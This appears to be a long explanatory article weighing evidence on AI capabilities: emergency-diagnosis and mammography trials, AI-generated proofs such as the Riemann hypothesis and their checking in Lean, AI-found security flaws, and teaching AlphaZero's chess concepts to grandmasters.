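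Two doctors graded how well each participant set out their reasoning in 20 teaching cases. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). But the model was not significantly better at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely.

Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a similar weakness in a study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Researchers tested 21 models on 29 standard cases presented in stages. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way. A list that includes the right diagnosis can still omit a condition the doctor needs to rule out.

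#### Seventy-six patients in Boston

For the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending physicians each proposed up to five diagnoses, using the text in the patient's record at three points: arrival, examination by the emergency doctor, and admission to hospital. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they usually said they couldn't tell.

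| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When the patients arrived, the model correctly diagnosed 51 of the 76 and the better physician 42. By admission, the difference had shrunk to two patients, which could easily be chance. One explanation is that broad knowledge helps most when there is little information and many diseases are possible. Test results then rule out most of those diseases for both the model and the physicians.

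The two physicians were specialists in internal medicine. They were a stronger baseline for these diagnoses than the mostly primary care doctors in Microsoft's 2025 study, but they weren't emergency physicians. They also had to work from text alone, so they couldn't see what a doctor at the bedside could, such as that a patient is grey and sweating.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objects to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in emergency decisions. The model gave second opinions on diagnosis but managed no patients. Brodeur and colleagues make much the same point. Emergency staff often have to decide who needs help first and where to send them, which they can do well without knowing the exact diagnosis.

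Nobody treated a patient on the model's advice, so the experiment could not measure whether its diagnoses would have helped. Wei Xing, a mathematician also quoted by the Science Media Centre, adds that the study has no analysis of which patients the model got wrong. The model misdiagnosed only about 25 patients on arrival, too few to show reliably whether its errors were concentrated among, say, elderly people or those who spoke little English.

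Brodeur and colleagues tested a model from 2024, and newer models are probably better at diagnosing from text. Other projects have begun to involve patients directly. DoNews reports that 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system from home before seeing a doctor, while another doctor supervised the conversation in real time. This feasibility study mainly tested whether the arrangement could work. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with doctors' own, but has not given a start date.

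### Randomised trials in imaging

A randomised trial can show what happens when a health service adopts an AI system. Patients are assigned at random to care with or without the AI, so the groups should be otherwise alike, and a large enough difference between them is probably due to the AI.

The most important example is MASAI, a trial of a narrow system for reading mammograms, which randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet*.

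In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The radiologists could also see areas the software had marked as suspicious.

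ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that this arrangement reduced the radiologists' work by 44% and that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers. If about a tenth of the women need a second reading, the expected saving is 45%, because the radiologists do 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled round. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

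HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The published rates imply roughly these totals for the two groups of about 53,000 women:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
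| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared. The medical reference service epocrates notes that the improvement in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density.

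The trial doesn't establish that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, as AusDoc's headline says. There were 82 cases among women screened with AI and 93 among those screened with standard reading, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to test whether screening with AI was no worse than standard reading, within a margin fixed in advance, and it met that test. The women screened with AI also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, which is encouraging, but those figures are based on even fewer cases.

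The table suggests that most of the extra cancers found with AI would not have caused symptoms within two years. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, yet only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Some of the extra cancers might have grown and become harder to treat by the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one, so sensitivity alone can't separate the two. The next screening round should help, because the women screened with AI should have fewer cancers left to find if the software mainly finds cancers early.

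MASAI has the strongest human baseline of these studies because it compared the AI-supported group with pairs of radiologists doing their usual work on real patients. It also came closest to measuring patients' outcomes, but it did not test whether AI reduced deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years and probably many more women.

A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't compare the software alone with a radiologist. It showed that one radiologist with the software, plus a second for the riskiest cases, can find more cancers than two radiologists without it.

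In 2023 Bryan He, David Ouyang and colleagues reported a trial comparing software with sonographers, who specialize in ultrasound. For each of about 3,500 heart scans, either the software or a sonographer estimated what share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Cardiologists then reviewed each estimate without being told where it came from. They substantially changed 27% of the sonographers' estimates but only 17% of the software's. The sonographers were a strong baseline because they make this measurement for a living. However, the trial judged the estimates by the cardiologists' opinions and didn't test whether patients did better.

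### The argument for AI without doctors

In a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone will outperform both doctors and doctors using AI at cognitive medical work, such as diagnosis. Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI and has backed companies that apply AI to health care, so he stands to gain if people accept the argument. The American Medical Association, which also has an interest because it represents doctors, replied that some of the studies are simulations and that patients struggle to get good advice from chatbots.

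Considerable evidence supports the prediction that AI will outdo doctors at diagnosis from text. MAI-DxO beat generalists by a wide margin, and o1 did better than two internists when information was scarce. Neither study compared AI with specialists in the disease each patient turned out to have, so the results give a family doctor more reason than a haematologist to trust a chatbot's suggestion.

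The claim that AI alone will beat doctors *with* AI is bolder, because it implies that the doctor makes the result worse. This can happen. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100. If a doctor corrects five of its 20 mistakes but overrules eight of its right answers, the pair gets only 77 right. A doctor helps only if they can tell often enough when the system is wrong.

Two of the experiments in Brodeur and colleagues' study included earlier results from doctors who had used GPT-4. On the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it. The doctors seem to have made little use of the model, even though it did better than they did. On the five treatment cases, by contrast, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, doctors with it 41% and doctors without it 34%. Xing suggests that the doctors in that experiment may have deferred to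 the model. Doctors using GPT-4 didn't improve on the model's own score in either experiment, which favours Emanuel and Khosla's view. But 11 written cases are a weak basis for a prediction about medicine, and later experiments on people working with AI provide more complete evidence.

MASAI can't settle the question, because it had no group in which the software worked alone. It does show that adding AI can improve a radiologist's work. The radiologists also kept the number of false alarms to about 800. Recalling every woman with a risk score of 10, about a tenth of the women, would have meant more than 5,000 recalls, nearly all of women without cancer. Software with a stricter cut-off would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers, and it might or might not match the radiologists overall.

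The AMA's point about simulations is correct for MAI-DxO and for five of Brodeur and colleagues' six experiments, but not for the Boston emergency records or MASAI. The evidence from those two is limited in a different way, because nobody acted on o1's diagnoses in Boston and radiologists remained responsible for every mammogram in MASAI.

None of these studies tests how well an AI can get information from real patients. In SDBench, the Gatekeeper knows the whole case and answers accurately in clinical language. In the Boston study, nurses and doctors had already questioned the patients and written down what mattered. The simulated patient who had swallowed hand sanitiser admitted it as soon as MAI-DxO asked, but a real patient might have lied or been too confused to answer. Someone using a chatbot at home may also leave out a crucial symptom because they don't know it matters.

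This is a good reason to doubt that patients typing questions into a chatbot will get the accuracy measured in these studies. It is a weaker objection to a hospital system that works from notes and test results collected by clinicians. Such a system might still be unsafe without supervision, and relying on it might gradually weaken doctors' skills, but these studies weren't designed to test either possibility. A fair test of Emanuel and Khosla's claim would randomly assign patients to doctors alone, doctors using AI, or AI whose decisions no doctor could overrule. An ethics committee would probably allow the last group only for low-risk decisions at first, such as clearing the mammograms with the lowest scores.

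## New results in mathematics, computing and security

Examinations and most clinical studies test AI systems on questions that somebody has already answered, so they can't show a system solving a problem that no specialist has solved. If a system settles an open problem and a verifier confirms the answer, it has got further than every specialist who tried. AI systems did this with several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science between May and November 2026.

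These results are best read like case reports in medicine. A report of one patient's recovery after an unusual treatment shows that recovery is possible, but it doesn't show how many other patients had the treatment and didn't recover.

### Joining distant fields

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well if you scale it so that a common distance becomes one unit. A point deep inside a grid has 8 others at a distance of √5, 16 at √65 and 24 at √325, because 5, 65 and 325 can each be written as a sum of two squares in more ways than the last. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, so the number of unit pairs can grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, the number of unit pairs eventually stays below n^1.01, or any other fixed power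 of n with an exponent above 1.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For arbitrarily large n, some arrangements of n points have more unit pairs than n raised to some fixed power greater than 1. An OpenAI researcher simply gave the model the problem, and it returned an argument a few pages long, which human experts checked.

The argument uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. Hardly any discrete geometers, the specialists in such problems, know this subject well. Discrete geometers had also spent most of their effort trying to prove Erdős right, so few people were looking for a counterexample.

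People already had both bodies of knowledge, and the deep part of the work was connecting them. Nobody told the model which two subjects to combine, so this result is much stronger evidence that models can combine different experts' knowledge than the experiments with artificial experts and chained facts. But a number theorist who was interested in the problem and doubted Erdős might have found the same answer, so the result doesn't show that the problem was beyond people.

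### New uses of known ideas

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and its errors depend on the zeros of the zeta function, the points where that function equals zero. Each zero is a complex number, and one with real part σ adds a fluctuation of about x^σ to the count of primes. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly ½.

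There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes up to 10²⁰. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for that range is off by at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁰, so it is correct to roughly eight figures.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number θ below 1. If θ were 0.9, the error in the estimated number of primes up to 10²⁰ could be around 10¹⁸, almost half the actual number. At 10¹⁰⁰, the error would be a negligible share. Before October 2026, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

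The results OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that specialists had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and another number theorist, Maksym Radziwiłł, had helped develop. Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

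Specialists had understood the proof within two weeks, presumably because they already knew the ideas it used. It was still a very deep result, which the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao called the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). So a proof can be extremely hard to find but fairly easy to follow for specialists who know the relevant ideas.

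The 3SUM algorithm from the same month is similar. Claude built it from an old identity, and two specialists could then simplify and strengthen the proof. The paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams covers another famous problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method takes about n³ steps for n points, and they lowered the exponent to 2.9995.

Computer scientists had relied on the assumed difficulty of both problems to argue that many others are slow too. They had proved, for example, many statements of the form "if 3SUM needs about n² steps, then this other problem is slow too". Because of a tiny improvement in speed, those statements no longer show that the other problems are slow, although slightly weaker versions may survive.

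### A new construction

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which can take one of k values. Every rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You pick a value for one variable, follow the rules from there and start again with another value if you reach a contradiction.

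The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes intractable as soon as the rules are slightly inconsistent. Even if we know that either 99% of the rules can hold together or at most 1% can, the conjecture implies that, for large enough k, deciding which is true is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A well-known method for splitting a network into two groups always cuts at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links. If the conjecture is true and, as is usually assumed, those hardest problems have no efficient solution, then no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage.

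Proving such a statement requires a procedure that turns any instance of a known hard problem into one of these puzzles. It must turn solvable instances into puzzles in which nearly every rule can hold, and unsolvable ones into puzzles in which almost none can. OpenAI's proof contains such a procedure, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz judged the proof's central construction to be completely new.

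That judgement is the best evidence among these cases that an AI system can do more than recombine known ideas, though it is mainly one specialist's opinion. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years and would have recognised most of the approaches people had tried. Moshkovitz's later talks on the idea show that a person could learn it.

The Unique Games proof may have seemed stranger than it was because it was poorly written. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on Mastodon, reports a colleague's view that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow got a better-written version of the proof by asking Claude for one.

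### A proof too long to read

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, produced it with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions related to the zeta function. Alpöge published no paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the release as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to publish. Reading it at ten minutes a page, eight hours every day, would take over 14 years.

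*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that number theorists understand well. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. A certain weighted sum over the primes would then have to exceed x^0.55 somewhere in every sufficiently late stretch of numbers. The hard estimate shows that combinations of such sums stay below a power of x with exponent barely above ½ from some number Y to Y^1.5, where Y can be as large as you like. So no such zero exists, and the same argument works for any real part above ½. Zeros also come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6, which leaves ½ as the only possible real part.

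The hard estimate is based on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related problem. The method limits how many points of a certain kind can exist by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The new proof gets a similar effect by chaining together theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √x lifts for primes up to x, or about a million for primes up to a trillion.

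Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the code, and that the rest built tools, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers who used software to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, or fewer than 1,300 pages by Jay's rough conversion.

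The proof therefore shrank by more than 99% in five days. Its original length came largely from how Alpöge and Claude had produced it and is a poor measure of how deep the mathematics is. A 1,300-page proof would still be very long, but mathematicians have dealt with longer ones.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows the rules. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

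A computer can run these checks without anyone following the argument, but it can't confirm that the theorem is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A Lean version written for all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

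This mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, since it may be easy to prove and look like a major result. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

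Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published one day after Alpöge's proof was released, answers them for that proof.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the mathematical one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
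| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Very unlikely. Several checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The last question is reasonable, because Lean's developers had fixed a bug of this kind only months earlier. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug, so using several protects against correlated errors better than running one checker many times. Two of these checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28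 minutes.

Luck played a large part in the answer to the first question. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how number theorists added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. They did this before any proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Alpöge's release had to supply its own statements for the related functions, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines those statements clause by clause. Some of the functions have extra zeros with real part exactly 0, which the hypothesis isn't about. The formal statement must therefore cover only zeros with real part strictly greater than 0, and a reader has to check that it does.

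The statements of other theorems take a lot of work to read. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it.

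A proof written only in prose is harder to verify. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no formal version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release have also been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

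### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as they know it is true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had already proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without that condition, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use them.

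Understanding is a different achievement, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen explains unusually clearly what it involves. Yuen studies games in which two players share quantum-entangled particles and answer a referee's questions without communicating. In 2016 he proved that if the players can't win one round with certainty, their chance of winning n rounds played at once falls towards zero at least as fast as some power of 1/n. The conjecture was that it falls exponentially, which is far faster. For example, if the first bound is 1% for 100 rounds, an exponential bound of 0.9ⁿ is about 0.003%.

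OpenAI proved the exponential version in the summer of 2026, starting where Yuen's paper had stopped. Yuen thought that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but that this would not explain why the approach made sense, whether some wider theory made it natural, or what else the technique could prove. OpenAI's paper covered routine preparations at length and introduced the crucial step as if it were obvious.

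An answer without an explanation can teach people even less. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard recounts an example from the Fields medallist Peter Scholze about elliptic curves, a type of equation whose rank measures the size of its set of solutions. When two mathematicians found a curve of rank 29, they gave a geometric explanation. The more recent curves of rank 30 and 31 were given only as equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

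There are degrees between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from the same week by how well people have understood them. Ranked first is a proof that an idealised fluid can develop infinite speeds or forces in finite time, which was presented in a readable paper. Next is a similar proof for fluids with friction, whose paper had a clear strategy but needed rewriting. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last, with only its Lean code available.

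The Riemann proof has moved along this range since then. Within two days, Rubinstein published a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that the guide doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a short derivation but still leaves out one essential bound. After 12 days, people had readable accounts of how the hard estimate leads to the hypothesis, but not of why the estimate is true.

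That missing part has practical value. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) reports that number theorists are now turning to a still more general version of the hypothesis. Someone who understands why the estimate holds can judge whether it will extend to that case, rather than having to try it, as they would if they knew only that the code compiles.

### Cryptography and software flaws

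AI systems have also found new results in computer security, where a result can often be checked by seeing whether a program runs or crashes. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature that depends on very large numbers being hard to factor. The weaknesses affect 1,024-bit keys (about 309 digits), which standards bodies have long advised people to replace. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that one weakness gets around older protections on signatures, while the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found the weaknesses within weeks.

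Cryptographers have studied RSA for nearly half a century, so finding new weaknesses in it is a sign of deep expertise. The practical risk is to old equipment that nobody has updated. The weaknesses don't imply that the longer keys in current use are unsafe.

The flaws AI systems find in ordinary software are impressive mainly for their number. By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

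A count of flaws is a weak measure of depth, because many of them may be mistakes that any competent specialist would have spotted with enough time to read the code. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that the extra flaws are about as dangerous as the earlier ones. But with twice as many flaws, defenders face about twice as many attacks.

People also have to fix the flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. According to the review, developers had fixed 217 of them, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to developers. Some of those reports were probably too recent for developers to have acted on. Still, with only about 4% of the listed flaws fixed, finding more isn't the most urgent need.

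### Failures that nobody reports

Companies usually announce only the problems their models solve. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the quantum games problem about a month before OpenAI announced its proof. The model made little progress, and the attempt would have gone unreported if a later one hadn't worked.

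A few projects published their failures as well as their successes. In 2025, Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI models ten unpublished research questions, and the entrants together solved over half. OpenAI's internal model later solved one in ten of the open problems it tried. These rates can't be compared because the problems differed enormously in difficulty.

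Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss than earlier results as a famous problem that happened to suit AI. His post is reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For decades, people had named this problem in advance as the sign of a dangerously capable system. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

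Yudkowsky's argument correctly rules out the suspicion that AI can only solve obscure problems or ones that happen to suit it, but it doesn't give a success rate. Measuring one requires a list of problems drawn up beforehand, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000. People had solved one before AI could help. AI systems settled two of the other six between September and November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis and a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. That is an astonishing rate for three months, but it comes from only six problems, and outsiders don't know how much effort has gone into the remaining four.

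### How much people contributed

The amount of human direction varied widely. The unit distance problem took one request. Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results also came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a realistic version of that setting. Claude then continued into areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered.

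In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage calls Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power, but guesses it is some of both. Settling the question would take an experiment in which people of different ability used the same model on the same problems.

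The Navier–Stokes result also built on earlier work by people. Fortnow's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) mentions a research programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. In a comment under the post, a reader argues that choosing a path is the hardest part of research, and that once people had found a promising one, many AI agents could explore it. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on computing to do so.

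That argument fits Navier–Stokes well but fits the unit distance problem badly, because people working on the unit distance problem had mostly been searching in the wrong direction. In every case, though, people had posed the question and recognised its importance, often many years earlier, so none of these results is evidence that a model can identify a question worth decades of attention.

### What is left for mathematicians

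Mathematicians have reacted very differently to these results. Scholze has said he will never use AI, and he belongs to an association whose members promise not to publish AI output. In September a group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models and to help pay for people to understand the results. Buzzard knows a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it at once, which left the student wondering what the point was. Buzzard himself is excited about the future of the field, although he had spent years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic did it in 11 days.

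Many mathematicians now say the goal was always understanding, and theorems were a means to it. They often cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston. Critics online accuse them of moving the goalposts. Buzzard admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems, but he argues that the winning proofs nearly always brought new understanding as well. Until recently, mathematicians had little need to separate proof from understanding, because a person who found a proof generally understood it.

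Plenty of work remains if the goal is understanding, as Persiflage tells students, but it isn't clear that people will do all of it. Rubinstein used AI systems to write the guide to the Riemann proof, and Claude rewrote the Unique Games paper more clearly when Fortnow asked. But Yuen spent an hour questioning ChatGPT about the quantum games proof and came away frustrated. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invites mathematicians to try using AI to deepen human understanding instead of replacing it.

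People may remain the judges of which results matter for longer. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but that doesn't make the result interesting. In one AlphaEvolve project, five mathematicians asked for networks with a large value of a certain quantity. When they studied the program's answer, they noticed that it contained enormous high-dimensional cubes, a structure they hadn't asked for and that had gone unseen for 50 years.

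Keeping the new mathematics usable also takes work. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI-written proofs but warn that a rush to put everything into Lean could do lasting damage. One obvious danger is a library full of definitions that nobody has read. Later proofs would depend on those definitions, and each could be logically valid yet prove something slightly different from what its users believe.

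## Teaching specialists what a machine has learned

Mathematicians can't build on the idea behind a machine-written proof until somebody learns that idea. Chess and Go provide more direct evidence of whether specialists can learn from a machine that is better than they are, because both games have good records of how professionals played before and after superhuman programs appeared.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

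AlphaZero may have something to teach chess specialists, because its strength seems to come from more than fast calculation. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. It detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. So something in the deeper layers is hard to describe in human terms, though this doesn't establish that it is useful knowledge.

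In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. Each layer of the network represents a chess position as a list of numbers, z, which has 16,384 entries in one of the layers they used. They assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, v. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, you multiply each number in v by the matching number in z and add up the results (v · z).

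To find v, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it had rejected. The idea behind the preferred line should be more strongly present in it at every step. They therefore looked for the v that

minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. (Some margin between the two sides is also necessary, because a v consisting only of zeros would otherwise qualify.) Suppose that z⁺ is (2, 1, 5) and z⁻ is (2, 3, 1). Then v = (0, 0, 1) gives the preferred line 5 and the rejected line 1, and it ignores the two numbers it doesn't need.

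Many solutions can fit a single comparison by accident, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off at later moves. They also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas the program learned late in training are more likely to be sophisticated.

Most of the resulting candidates were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether another program could learn the concept. This "student" was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

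The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from grandmasters' games, then measured how accurately each set could reconstruct v. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

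"Novel" here means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, as measured using AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster may still know all the ideas that make up the concept but never have combined them in that way.

### What four grandmasters learned

For each concept, Schut and colleagues found positions in which AlphaZero's plan relied on that concept, and gave them as puzzles to the grandmasters, who included current and former world champions. The grandmasters received no explanations in words.

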